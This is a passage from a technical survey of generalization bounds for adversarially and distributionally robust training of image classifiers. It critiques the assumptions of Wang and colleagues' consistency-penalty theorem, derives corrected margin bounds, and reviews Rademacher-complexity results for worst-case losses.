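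An and Gao (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization*, do so with gradients. If $\varepsilon$ is small and the loss is smooth, the highest loss within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ is close to $g(x)$ plus $\varepsilon$ times the length of the gradient of $g$ at $x$. The complexity of the worst-case loss then splits into two parts. In the $W_\infty$ case, for losses that are $L$-Lipschitz and whose gradients are too, the difference between the worst-case risk and the worst-case training risk is, with probability at least $1-2e^{-t}$, at most

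$$2\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)+M\sqrt{\frac{t}{2n}}+\varepsilon\left(2\mathfrak R_n(\partial\mathcal G)+L\sqrt{\frac{t}{2n}}\right)+C\varepsilon^2,$$

where $\partial\mathcal G$ is the class of gradient lengths and $C$ is a constant. The first two terms are those of the bound without an adversary, and the price of robustness is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and shrinks with more data. The last term does not shrink with more data. It measures how far the loss departs from a straight line within the neighbourhood, which confines the result to small perturbations. Losses with kinks add a further term that depends on how much data lies near them.

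### Two methods from 2025

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, enlarge the Wasserstein ball to allow for sampling error. They do this to address robust overfitting, in which robustness on test data declines later in training even as the training loss keeps falling. The enlarged set contains every distribution the adversary can reach by moving the training sample by at most $\varepsilon$ in Wasserstein distance, then reweighting the result by at most $\gamma$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here $\gamma$ is the allowance for statistical error, not the margin of the ramp loss. A very large penalty for changing labels keeps the adversary from altering them.

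Their theorem uses the same pushforward as Tu and colleagues. With probability at least

$$1-e^{-n\gamma}\left(\frac4\tau\right)^{m(\tau)},$$

the per-example worst-case risk of every model is at most its largest risk over the set with Wasserstein radius $\varepsilon+\sigma$. Here $\sigma$ is a safety margin, $\tau$ is $\sigma$ divided by the diameter of the data space plus 1 (for $W_1$), and $m(\tau)$ is the number of balls of radius $\tau$ needed to cover that space. The richness of the model class does not enter, and the loss need not be Lipschitz.

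The covering number is the theorem's weak point, because the probability is positive only if $\gamma$ exceeds $m(\tau)\log(4/\tau)/n$. Liu and colleagues reply that images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But if distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, covering a 26-dimensional cube of side 1 still takes $5^{26}\approx1.5\times10^{18}$ balls of radius 0.1. With 50,000 images, $\gamma$ would have to be around $10^{14}$, but the experiments use 0.1. The theorem therefore motivates the method but guarantees nothing for the networks they trained.

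Those experiments used a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data and attacked with ten steps of projected gradient descent, which changed each colour value by at most 8/255.

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| Wasserstein-robust training | 83.9% | 53.2% | 46.6% |
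| Earlier method that allows for sampling error | 84.0% | 51.2% | 47.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 83.3% | 52.0% | 48.6% |

The new method lost the least robustness by the end of training, but its best robust accuracy was slightly below that of ordinary adversarial training. A developer who stops training at the right moment would therefore gain no robust accuracy from it. On CIFAR-100, the method similarly raised final robust accuracy from 21.9% to 23.1% but lowered the best value from 29.4% to 29.0%. Doubling $\gamma$ to 0.2 reduced overfitting further, but lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to 80.4%.

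*DRO-Augment Framework* (Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis, 2025) combines distributional robustness with data augmentation. It transforms each training batch of images with an existing augmentation method, then minimises the loss plus $\rho$ times the length of its gradient with respect to the input. By the same first-order argument that An and Gao use, this penalised loss approximates the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$.

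Their theorem compares the trained network with the best function in a class of smooth functions of $d$ variables, where $\alpha$ counts the available derivatives and must exceed $d/2$. For small $\rho$ and a suitably sized sparse network, the difference in worst-case risk is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}+\rho\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}+\rho^2.$$

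The proof applies the sup-norm cover directly to the worst-case losses. For images of 784 pixels, the smoothness condition requires more than 392 derivatives. The theorem also treats the $n$ training examples as independent and has no term for the augmentation transformations, so it cannot explain any benefit of combining the two techniques.

Hu and colleagues measured that benefit with three augmentation methods. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, AugMix combines several random alterations of one image, and NoisyMix adds noise to blended images. The gradient penalty raised accuracy under an attack of 8/255 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey clothing images, from 18.4% to 23.2% with Mixup, from 25.0% to 30.9% with AugMix and from 28.7% to 33.5% with NoisyMix. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other common corruptions, where, for instance, accuracy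 with AugMix rose from 87.1% to 88.2%.

Augmentation accounted for most of the improvement when Hu and colleagues tested the components separately on Fashion-MNIST. Under attack, a network with neither the penalty nor augmented images scored 9.4%. The penalty alone raised this to 13.2%, augmented images alone to 30.5%, and the two together to 35.4%.

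## A bound for augmentation families with a consistency penalty

Rotating an image moves it a long way in pixel space but may hardly change a classifier's output. A bound for rotations can therefore use distances between outputs instead of between images. If the outputs are vectors of class probabilities, the $\ell_1$ distance between two of them (the sum of the absolute differences between their entries) is at most 2.

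Wang and colleagues proved such a bound in their 2020 preprint and revised it in their 2022 conference paper. They wanted theoretical support for a consistency penalty, a training term that penalises the distance between a model's outputs on an example and on its transformed copy.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The classifier's output $f(x;\theta)$ is a vector of class probabilities computed with the softmax function, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Write $f_y(x)$ for the probability of the correct label. For each training example $x_i$, let $x_i'$ be the transformed version with the lowest such probability:

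$$x_i'=a_i(x_i),\qquad a_i\in\arg\min_{a\in\mathcal A}f_{y_i}(a(x_i)).$$

The usual training loss for such a classifier is the cross-entropy, $-\log f_y(x)$, so $x_i'$ is also the version with the highest loss. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)\;\le\;\hat r(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^n\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1+\phi(|\Theta|,n,\delta).$$

Here $\hat r(\theta)$ is the error rate on the unaltered training examples, the sum is the consistency penalty, and $\phi$ is the complexity term from any ordinary generalisation bound. Wang and colleagues give the finite-class bound and the Rademacher bound as examples.

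They make six assumptions:

- A1 (dependence preservation): a transformation never changes the correct label, and transformed versions of independent examples are still independent.
- A2 (efficiency): the output on a transformed example is at least as close to the output on its own original as to the output on any other training example, $\|f(a(x_i))-f(x_i)\|_1\le\min_{j\ne i}\|f(a(x_i))-f(x_j)\|_1$.
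- A3 (vertices): the family contains two extreme transformations, $a^+$ and $a^-$, whose output distributions are at least as far apart in Wasserstein distance as those of any other pair.
- A4: the conditions of the chosen ordinary bound hold, such as independent examples and a finite class.
- A5: the same distribution is worst for the true risk and for the training risk, $\arg\max_{P'}r_{P'}(\theta)=\arg\max_{P'}\hat r_{P'}(\theta)$, where $P'$ ranges over the distributions that the transformations can create from $P$.
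- A6: whenever a transformation changes the prediction, the probability of the correct label falls by a factor of at least $e\approx2.72$ (the ratio condition). In addition, $f_y(a(x))\ge1$ for every example and transformation (the certainty condition).

The theorem uses all of these except A3, which matters only for a later lemma about the two extreme transformations.

### How the proof runs

The proof opens with a lemma about the worst-case training risk. By the pushforward lemma of Tu and colleagues, the per-example worst-case risk equals the ordinary risk on the pseudo-distribution. A5 provides one distribution that is worst for both the true and the training risk, and A1 keeps the transformed examples independent. Wang and colleagues then apply the ordinary bound to that distribution and obtain

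$$r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)\le\hat r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)+\phi(|\Theta|,n,\delta).$$

The rest of the proof bounds the difference between $\hat r_{\text{ex}}$ and $\hat r$. If the family includes the identity, this difference is the share of training examples that the model classifies correctly until someone transforms them. For each such example, the ratio condition makes $\log f_y$ fall by at least 1. For all other examples $\log f_y$ falls or stays the same, so

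$$\hat r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)-\hat r(\theta)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\log f_{y_i}(x_i)-\log f_{y_i}(x_i')\big].$$

The logarithm has slope $1/t$ at $t$, which is at most 1 when $t\ge1$. The certainty condition puts every relevant probability in that range. Wang and colleagues then use a duality theorem for the Wasserstein distance, by which the average of a function with slope at most 1 differs between two distributions by no more than the $W_1$ distance between them. This lets them replace the sum of logarithms with the distance between the outputs on the original and transformed examples.

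A final proposition turns the Wasserstein distance into a consistency penalty. Between two samples of $n$ equally weighted points, the cheapest transport plan pairs the points one to one, so

$$W_1=\min_\sigma\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|f(x_i)-f(x'_{\sigma(i)})\|_1,$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all possible pairings. Finding the best pairing is expensive for large samples. Under A2, though, each transformed output is at least as close to its own original as to any other, so no other pairing lowers the total, and one can simply match each example with its own copy.

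### A sum that should be an average

The theorem sums the distances over all training examples instead of averaging them. With 50,000 examples and a distance of 0.01 for each, the penalty is 500, while the error rate being bounded is at most 1. The proof includes a factor of $1/n$, but the proposition about the Wasserstein distance omits it, so it is missing from the theorem too. The theorem is still true, because a sum of non-negative distances is at least as large as their average, but the bound is vacuous. Restoring the factor reduces the penalty in the example to 0.01.

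### Two conditions on the outputs

A2 is unnecessary for an upper bound. The Wasserstein distance is the minimum over all pairings, and matching each example with its own copy is one such pairing, so the paired distance is at least as large as the Wasserstein distance. Wang and colleagues use A2 to prove that the two are equal, but the inequality is enough for the theorem.

The Wasserstein distance between outputs also ignores labels, which makes it a risky intermediate step. Suppose one image belongs to class 1 and has output $(0.9,0.1)$, another belongs to class 2 and has output $(0.1,0.9)$, and a transformation swaps the two outputs. The set of outputs is the same as before, so the Wasserstein distance is 0, yet the error rate has risen from 0 to 1. A2 rules this case out, but a direct comparison, which appears in neither version of the paper, removes the need for A2 and for the Wasserstein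 distance altogether. Under the certainty condition, each example satisfies

$$\log f_{y_i}(x_i)-\log f_{y_i}(x_i')\le|f_{y_i}(x_i)-f_{y_i}(x_i')|\le\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1,$$

and averaging over the examples gives the penalty.

The certainty condition is a much more serious problem. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the condition requires the model to give the correct label a probability of exactly 1 on every transformed version of every training example. A softmax function with finite inputs and at least two classes never returns exactly 1. If numerical rounding produced exactly 1 in every case, the model would have no training errors under any transformation and the penalty would be 0, so the theorem would add nothing to the lemma it is based on.

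One could instead assume that $f_y(a(x))\ge c$ for some smaller constant $c$. The slope of the logarithm is then at most $1/c$, so the penalty grows by that factor, which is ten for $c=0.1$. But if the model is confidently wrong about even one training image, $c$ must be close to 0.

The ratio condition can also fail. With two classes, if the probability of the correct label falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the prediction changes, but 0.55 is only 1.22 times 0.45.

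### Finite classes do not need A5

For a finite class, the worst-case lemma follows from Hoeffding's inequality without A5. Wang and colleagues do not give this argument, but it takes only a few lines. Fix a model $\theta$ and define

$$h_\theta(x,y)=\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\mathbf 1[\text{the model mislabels }a(x)],$$

which equals 1 if some transformation of $x$ causes an error and 0 otherwise. The expected value of $h_\theta$ is $r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)$, and its average over the training set is $\hat r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)$. As for any fixed loss, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then give, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every model in the class,

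$$r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)\le\hat r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Theta|+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the worst-case lemma with the $\phi$ that Wang and colleagues list for finite classes. In the earlier example of 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, the complexity term therefore stays at 0.022. The number of transformations does not appear in the bound, so the family may be infinite.

The argument also makes the independence half of A1 redundant. Once the model is fixed, the worst version of each example depends only on that example, so the worst versions are independent if the original examples are. Independence can fail for augmentation methods that combine several images, such as Mixup. The other half of A1, that transformations preserve labels, is still needed, because otherwise the bound would count correct answers as errors.

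### What A5 hides for infinite classes

Tu and colleagues faced a pseudo-distribution that changes with the model, and A5 does not remove this obstacle for an infinite class. If the adversary may choose a transformation for each example separately, moving every example to its most harmful version maximises both the true and the training risk, whatever the sample. A worst distribution common to both risks therefore always exists, but it still differs from model to model.

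If $P'$ ranges only over distributions in which one transformation applies to every example, A5 becomes a real restriction and can fail because of sampling error. For instance, if two rotations have true error rates of 20% and 21%, the first can easily have the higher error rate on a sample of 100 images.

An ordinary bound holds for all models at once on a single distribution. To cover the adversary, $\phi$ has to measure the class of worst-case losses, but Wang and colleagues define its Rademacher version with the class of ordinary losses.

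An artificial example shows how much this can matter. Suppose no two images are alike and the family contains the identity and one rotation. For every set of $n$ images, let the class include a classifier that correctly labels all upright images and the rotated copies of those $n$ images, but mislabels the rotated copy of every other image. Training can select the classifier corresponding to the training set. Its worst-case training risk is 0, but its per-example worst-case risk on new images is 1.

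Every classifier in the class has zero loss on upright images, so the Rademacher complexity of the ordinary losses is 0. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the worst-case lemma would then bound the risk by 0.012. But the worst-case losses can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s on the sample, so their Rademacher complexity is 1/2. The Rademacher term is twice that, or 1, which makes the corrected bound vacuous, as it should be.

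Computing the complexity of the ordinary losses on rotated images would also reveal the problem here, because the rotation is the worst transformation for every classifier in the class. In general, different classifiers have different worst transformations, so no single distribution works for all of them.

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, make no assumption like A5. They take the maximum for each example in both the true and the training risk, as in $r_{\text{ex}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{ex}}$, and bound the complexity of the resulting class. Their learner may combine several classifiers at random, and their adversary has at most $k$ options for each input. For two labels and a class of VC dimension $v$, the number of examples required for accuracy $\varepsilon$ is of order

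$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(k\log k\cdot v+\log\frac1\delta\Big).$$

The factor $k\log k$ comes from the maximum and grows without limit as the family grows, whereas $\phi$ in the theorem of Wang and colleagues does not depend on the family.

Wang and colleagues concede that A5 "appears very strong", but argue that the success of adversarial training suggests it may be much weaker in practice. That success does show that a low worst-case training risk can accompany improved robustness on new data. But the robust overfitting measured by Liu and colleagues shows that the relation between the two depends on the model and on when training stops. A complexity term would have to account for this.

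### A margin bound that replaces A6

A bound with a consistency penalty can do without A6 if it takes the model's confidence into account. The following derivation repairs the theorem and is not in either paper. Define the probability margin of a training example as the probability of the correct label minus the highest probability of any other label,

$$\gamma_i=f_{y_i}(x_i)-\max_{j\ne y_i}f_j(x_i).$$

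Suppose $\gamma_i\ge m$ for some $m>0$ and a transformation $a$ causes an error. Then some wrong label $j$ is at least as probable as the correct one on $a(x_i)$. The difference $f_{y_i}-f_j$ was at least $m$ before the transformation and is at most 0 afterwards. The two probabilities therefore changed by at least $m$ in total, so $\|f(x_i)-f(a(x_i))\|_1\ge m$.

Every example that the adversary can turn into an error thus either has a margin below $m$ or moves by at least $m$. In the latter case its distance divided by $m$ is at least 1. Averaging over the training set gives

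$$\hat r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)\le\frac{\#\{i:\gamma_i<m\}}{n}+\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\|f(x_i)-f(a(x_i))\|_1.$$

If 6% of the examples have a margin below $m=0.5$ and the mean distance is 0.02, the worst-case training risk is at most $0.06+0.02/0.5=0.10$. Adding the finite-class complexity term of 0.022 calculated above limits the risk on new data to about 0.12. The bound on training risk holds for every sample and every $m$, so a developer can choose the best $m$ after training.

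The bound takes the maximum over distances, and the theorem's $x_i'$ cannot be used instead because it can miss a transformation that causes an error. For example, with three classes, the first of which is correct, one transformation might give the probabilities $(0.40,0.30,0.30)$ and another $(0.45,0.55,0)$. The theorem selects the first transformation because it gives the correct label a lower probability, but only the second causes an error.

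Both terms of the margin bound are necessary. A model that ignores its input and always returns the same probabilities has a penalty of 0. With ten equally common classes, however, at least 90% of its training examples have a margin below $m$, so the bound on its risk is correctly high. Wang and colleagues warn of this degenerate solution, which training approaches if the penalty has too much weight.

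The margin bound is never tighter than the worst-case training risk, so when the family is small, a developer can calculate $\hat r_{\text{ex}}$ exactly and use the worst-case lemma directly. The penalty is useful because it measures distances between outputs, which change gradually with the parameters and can therefore be reduced by gradient-based training. A small change in the parameters usually leaves an error rate exactly the same, so a gradient method cannot reduce the error rate directly.

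### Training with only two transformations

A large family makes the search for $x_i'$ expensive. Wang and colleagues therefore add a lemma that needs only the extreme transformations $a^+$ and $a^-$ of A3, such as rotations by 0 and 60 degrees. Writing $\hat r_a$ for the training error when $a$ applies to every example, and with the sum again replaced by an average, the lemma states that

$$r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)\le\frac{\hat r_{a^+}+\hat r_{a^-}}{2}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|f(a^+(x_i))-f(a^-(x_i))\|_1+\phi(|\Theta|,n,\delta).$$

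The lemma also assumes that some transformation in the family has a training error equal to the average of the two extremes.

According to the proof, the outputs under $a^+$ and $a^-$ are at least as far apart as the outputs on the original examples and on their worst versions. But A3 compares only single transformations, each applied to every example, so it does not cover the worst versions, which may use a different transformation for each example.

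Take 100 images of the same class and a family of 100 transformations. The identity causes no errors, one rotation causes errors on images 1 and 2, and each of the other 98 transformations causes an error on just one image, a different one of images 3 to 100. Suppose every error moves the output from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, a distance of 2. The identity and the rotation are then the most distant pair, with a mean distance of 0.04. Their average training error is 0.01, the same as the training error of each of the other 98 transformations. The training part of the lemma's bound is $0.01+0.04=0.05$. An adversary who chooses a transformation for each image causes an error on all 100, so the worst-case training risk is 1.

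This example satisfies A1, A2, A3 and the ratio condition. It violates the certainty condition, but so does every real softmax classifier.

A corrected version of the lemma holds for the worst single transformation. Let $s_m$ be the share of training examples whose margin after $a^+$ is below $m$. Suppose that $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the most distant pair on the training set when the Wasserstein distance may match outputs only within the same class. Then every transformation $a$ in the family satisfies

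$$\hat r_a(\theta)\le s_m+\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^n\|f(a^+(x_i))-f(a^-(x_i))\|_1.$$

The bound follows from pairing the outputs under $a$ with those under $a^+$ so that the total distance is as small as possible. Each error under $a$ is paired either with an output of margin below $m$, which $s_m$ counts, or with one at a distance of at least $m$. The minimum total distance is at most the corresponding minimum for the two extremes, which is at most the paired distance in the formula. For finite model classes and augmentation families, a union bound over models and transformations extends the result to new data. With 1,000 models, five rotations, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the complexity term is 0.024.

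Even this version depends on A3, which concerns outputs, not images. A rotation by 30 degrees lies between 0 and 60 degrees, but a network's outputs at 30 degrees need not lie between its outputs at 0 and 60. Training with the penalty makes this more likely to matter, because it pulls the outputs at 0 and 60 degrees together and leaves those at 30 degrees unconstrained. In Wang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, a ResNet-34 trained with the penalty on CIFAR-10 was 84.9% accurate at 0 degrees and 82.8% at 60 degrees, but 74.6% at 30 degrees.

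### The theory as support for a training method

Wang and colleagues present the theorem as "analytical support" for a training method they had already found to work well. The method combines adversarial training over the whole family with a consistency penalty. The 2020 preprint does not rank methods by their bounds, since a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller risk.

Wang and colleagues recommend a different penalty from the one in the theorem. They use the squared $\ell_2$ distance (the sum of squared differences) between the logits, which are the scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. They give two practical reasons: the $\ell_1$ distance is not differentiable everywhere, and gradients pass poorly through the softmax.

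A short calculation, again not in the papers, connects the two penalties. When the logits change in a direction $v$, the probabilities $p_j$ change at a total rate of $\sum_jp_j|v_j-\bar v|$, where $\bar v=\sum_jp_jv_j$. This mean deviation is at most the largest $|v_j|$, and hence at most the $\ell_2$ length of $v$. The $\ell_1$ distance between two probability vectors therefore never exceeds the $\ell_2$ distance between their logits. Since an average is at most the square root of the average square,

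$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_a\|f(x_i)-f(a(x_i))\|_1\le\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_a\|u(x_i)-u(a(x_i))\|_2^2},$$

where $u(x)$ is the vector of logits. A mean squared logit distance of 0.0004 thus guarantees a mean distance of at most 0.02 in the margin bound. The guarantee requires the transformation that moves the logits furthest, however, while the training method selects the one with the highest loss.

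Experiments from 2020 do not clearly favour the recommended penalty over the one in the theorem, an $\ell_1$ penalty on probabilities. Wang and colleagues compared the two on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with changes of texture, rotation and contrast, training with one fixed extreme transformation. The $\ell_1$ penalty matched or slightly exceeded the worst-case accuracy of the recommended penalty in four of the six tests. The recommended penalty did better on both rotation tests, with 95.3% against 94.2% on MNIST and 51.7% against 47.8% on CIFAR-10. The 2022 paper reports that penalties on probabilities gave substantially worse results, but omits the figures.

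Adding the recommended penalty to worst-case training usually helped. It raised worst-case accuracy under rotation from 94.0% to 98.8% on MNIST and from 60.1% to 64.9% on CIFAR-10. However, it lowered worst-case accuracy under contrast changes on CIFAR-10 from 67.1% to 63.3%.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) had already studied a closely related method in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. They report that such penalties reduced the relative error on adversarially transformed CIFAR-10 images by 20%. They also prove that robustness need not reduce ordinary accuracy when the transformations form a group, meaning that combining or undoing them always gives another transformation in the family. The proof assumes infinite data, so it does not address how training risk relates to risk on new examples.

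### Later work on averaged transformations

More recent theory has found cleaner ways to separate the effect of augmentation, but for transformations drawn at random. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematics Framework of Artificial Shifted Population Risk*, split the expected cross-entropy on randomly transformed examples $x'$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb E[-\log f_y(x')]=\mathbb E[-\log f_y(x)]+\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{f_y(x)}{f_y(x')}\right].$$

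This is an exact identity and does not require counterparts of A2, A5 or A6. The last term acts as a consistency penalty, though it can be negative if the transformations make the model more confident in the correct label. To relate the risk to training data, Yang and colleagues assume a generic complexity term like that of Wang and colleagues, with an extra argument for the dependence between copies of an image. They do not derive the term's size.

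The same split yields another bound on the worst-case training risk. A classifier that mislabels an example gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy there is at least $\log2$. It follows that

$$\hat r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)\le\frac{1}{n\log2}\sum_{i=1}^n\left[-\log f_{y_i}(x_i)+\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\log\frac{f_{y_i}(x_i)}{f_{y_i}(a(x_i))}\right].$$

If the expression in brackets averages 0.069, the worst-case training risk is at most about 0.10. Unlike the margin bound, this bound has no threshold to choose, but a single confident error can make it very large.

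Yang and colleagues argue that the penalty term can disturb the learning of important features early in training, so they multiply it by a coefficient below 1. A coefficient of 0.5 performed best in their experiments. By the identity above, using 0.5 is the same as minimising the plain average of the losses on original and transformed images. They calculate that the variance of the estimated penalty is inversely proportional to the total number of copies, but they treat the original images as fixed, which leaves out the variation between them.

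Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, also study the average over random transformations. They bound the expected generalisation gap by three quantities: how far augmentation shifts the data distribution, how much the trained model depends on the particular training examples, and how sensitive it is to the choice of transformations. All three depend on the largest distance that a transformation can move an input. Increasing this distance regularises the model more, making it less dependent on individual examples, but also moves the augmented data further from the original and increases bias and sensitivity to the transformations. Such a bound does not limit the per-example worst-case risk. In the example with 100 images and 100 transformations, the average error is 1%, but an adversary can cause an error on every image.

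## Proofs that measure the complexity of the worst-case loss

As the artificial example in the previous section showed, a sound complexity term has to measure the worst-case losses. The most direct proofs do so without a pseudo-distribution. For each model, define the worst-case loss on an example as

$$\tilde g(x,y)=\sup_{a\in\mathcal A}\ell(f(a(x);\theta),y),$$

and let $\tilde{\mathcal G}$ be the class of these functions, the worst-case loss class. Each $\tilde g$ is a function of one example with values between 0 and 1, so the ordinary Rademacher theorem applies to it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

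$$r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)\le\hat r_{\text{ex}}(\theta)+2\mathfrak R_n(\tilde{\mathcal G})+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This holds for rotations as well as for small perturbations. It is also fairly tight, since Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, point out that the largest gap between risk and training risk in a class is of the same order as its Rademacher complexity. The hard part is calculating $\mathfrak R_n(\tilde{\mathcal G})$.

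### The linear case

Let the labels be $+1$ and $-1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of $w\cdot x$. The margin $y\,w\cdot x$ is positive when the prediction is right. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary of size $\varepsilon$ may change every coordinate of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$. To lower the margin as far as possible, it moves coordinate $j$ by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of $y\,w_j$, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_j|$. Adding up the coordinates gives

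$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}y\,w\cdot x'=y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

The reduction is the same for every example. If the loss never increases with the margin, the worst-case loss is the loss at this reduced margin. By the contraction lemma, it is then enough to bound the complexity of the reduced margins, which form the class $\tilde{\mathcal F}$. Let $\mathcal F$ be the class of linear functions with $\|w\|_p\le B$, and write $S=\sum_i\sigma_i$ for the sum of the random signs. Then

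$$\mathfrak R_n(\tilde{\mathcal F})=\frac1n\,\mathbb E\sup_{\|w\|_p\le B}\Big[w\cdot\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i-\varepsilon S\|w\|_1\Big].$$

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. The first part gives the ordinary complexity $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$, because multiplying a random sign by a label leaves it random. In the second part, the best $w$ is 0 when $S$ is positive and has the largest possible $\ell_1$ norm when $S$ is negative. That largest norm is $Bd^{1-1/p}$, which a vector with equal entries attains. The expected value of $\max(0,-S)$ is half that of $|S|$, so it is at most $\sqrt n/2$. Hence

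$$\mathfrak R_n(\tilde{\mathcal F})\le\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)+\frac{\varepsilon B\,d^{1-1/p}}{2\sqrt n}.$$

A symmetry argument gives a lower bound. Flipping all the signs, or replacing $w$ by $-w$, leaves the complexity unchanged, so either term in the brackets may change sign. Average two versions in which the $S$ terms cancel, and what remains is $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$. Average two in which the data terms cancel, and only the $S$ term remains. Since the expected value of $|S|$ is at least $\sqrt{n/2}$,

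$$\mathfrak R_n(\tilde{\mathcal F})\ge\max\Big\{\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F),\ \frac{\varepsilon B\,d^{1-1/p}}{2\sqrt{2n}}\Big\}.$$

Yin and colleagues proved this pair of bounds with looser constants. The constants here come from Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, who also allow attacks of limited size in any $\ell_r$ norm. The factor $d^{1-1/p}$ then becomes $\max(1,d^{1-1/r-1/p})$. For images with 784 pixels it takes these values:

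| Norm that limits the attack | $\ell_1$ limit on weights | $\ell_2$ limit on weights | $\ell_\infty$ limit on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | 28 | 784 |

The extra term is also consistent with the gradient bound of An and Gao. The gradient of a linear margin has the same norm everywhere ($\|w\|_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack), so their first-order approximation is exact in this case.

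For example, suppose there are 60,000 images, each with 784 pixels and Euclidean length at most 10, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and weight vectors of length at most 1. The ordinary complexity is at most $10/\sqrt{60{,}000}\approx0.041$, and the adversary adds at most 0.0057. If the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights is at most 1 instead, the adversary adds only 0.0002.

### How much the dimension matters

A weight vector of Euclidean length 1 that spreads its weight evenly over 784 pixels has an $\ell_1$ norm of 28, so an $\ell_1$ limit of 1 excludes it. Raising the limit to 28 would allow it but bring back the dimension factor. The limit therefore helps only if a few pixels are enough to tell the classes apart.

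The factor $\sqrt d$ for an $\ell_2$ limit also depends on inputs keeping the same $\ell_2$ norm as the dimension grows. If image resolution doubles in both directions and pixel values still run from 0 to 1, $d$ quadruples and the norm of a typical image doubles. The ordinary complexity bound and the adversary's term then both double, so their ratio stays the same.

Yin and colleagues kept the length fixed when they tested the prediction. They trained linear classifiers for ten digits on three versions of 1,000 random MNIST images. One version kept the original 784 pixels, one merged each block of four pixels into one to give 196, and one split each pixel into four that were half as bright to give 3,136. The robust generalisation gap grew with the dimension. But halving the brightness without changing $\varepsilon$ doubles the attack relative to the image's contrast, so the experiment does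 not isolate the effect of dimension. In a separate test, an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights reduced the gap.

*Concave Certificates* (2026) reports the opposite trend for convolutional networks, also trained on 1,000 MNIST images. The gap was larger with 196 input dimensions than with 3,136, and it did not grow sharply when the networks became deeper or wider. These results don't contradict the linear theorem, which does not cover such networks, but they are a reason not to use its $\sqrt d$ dependence to predict measured error for networks.

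*Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2019) gives nearly the same bound for linear classifiers as Yin and colleagues, though the two papers describe their results differently. Khim and Loh found that adversarial perturbations have "somewhat limited effects" on generalisation, whereas Yin and colleagues call the dimension dependence unavoidable. Khim and Loh place a separate limit $M$ on the norm that the adversary exploits ($\|w\|_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ attack), so their extra term, $\varepsilon M/(2\sqrt n)$, does not contain $d$ explicitly. If only the Euclidean norm of $w$ is limited, $M$ has to be $\sqrt d$ times that limit.

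With $K$ classes, the bound of Yin and colleagues for linear classifiers multiplies the adversarial term by $2K^{3/2}/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the margin at which the ramp loss reaches 0. For ten classes and $\gamma=1$, this factor is about 63.

### Networks and substitute losses

The worst-case margin of a neural network has no simple formula, because finding the lowest score near an input is a non-convex problem. Yin and colleagues still proved that, for ReLU networks in which the product of the layers' spectral norms may be as large as $s$, the complexity of the worst-case margins under an $\ell_\infty$ attack is at least a constant times $s\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$. They contrast this with a non-adversarial bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky that grows only logarithmically with the dimension. The comparison is not exact, because the non-adversarial bound also assumes a limit on a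 second norm of every weight matrix.

For upper bounds, Khim and Loh replace the network with one that is easier to analyse and never safer. Their "tree transform" lets the adversary choose a separate perturbation for every path from the input to the output. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units has 10,000 such paths. Each first-layer unit then faces a linear problem, which has the solution derived above. Let $h$ be the number of hidden layers, $\rho$ the largest input length, and $F$ and $Q$ limits on the Frobenius norm of the first weight matrix and on the relevant norm of its rows. Let $A$ limit the product, over the later layers, of the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit. The complexity of the transformed networks is at most

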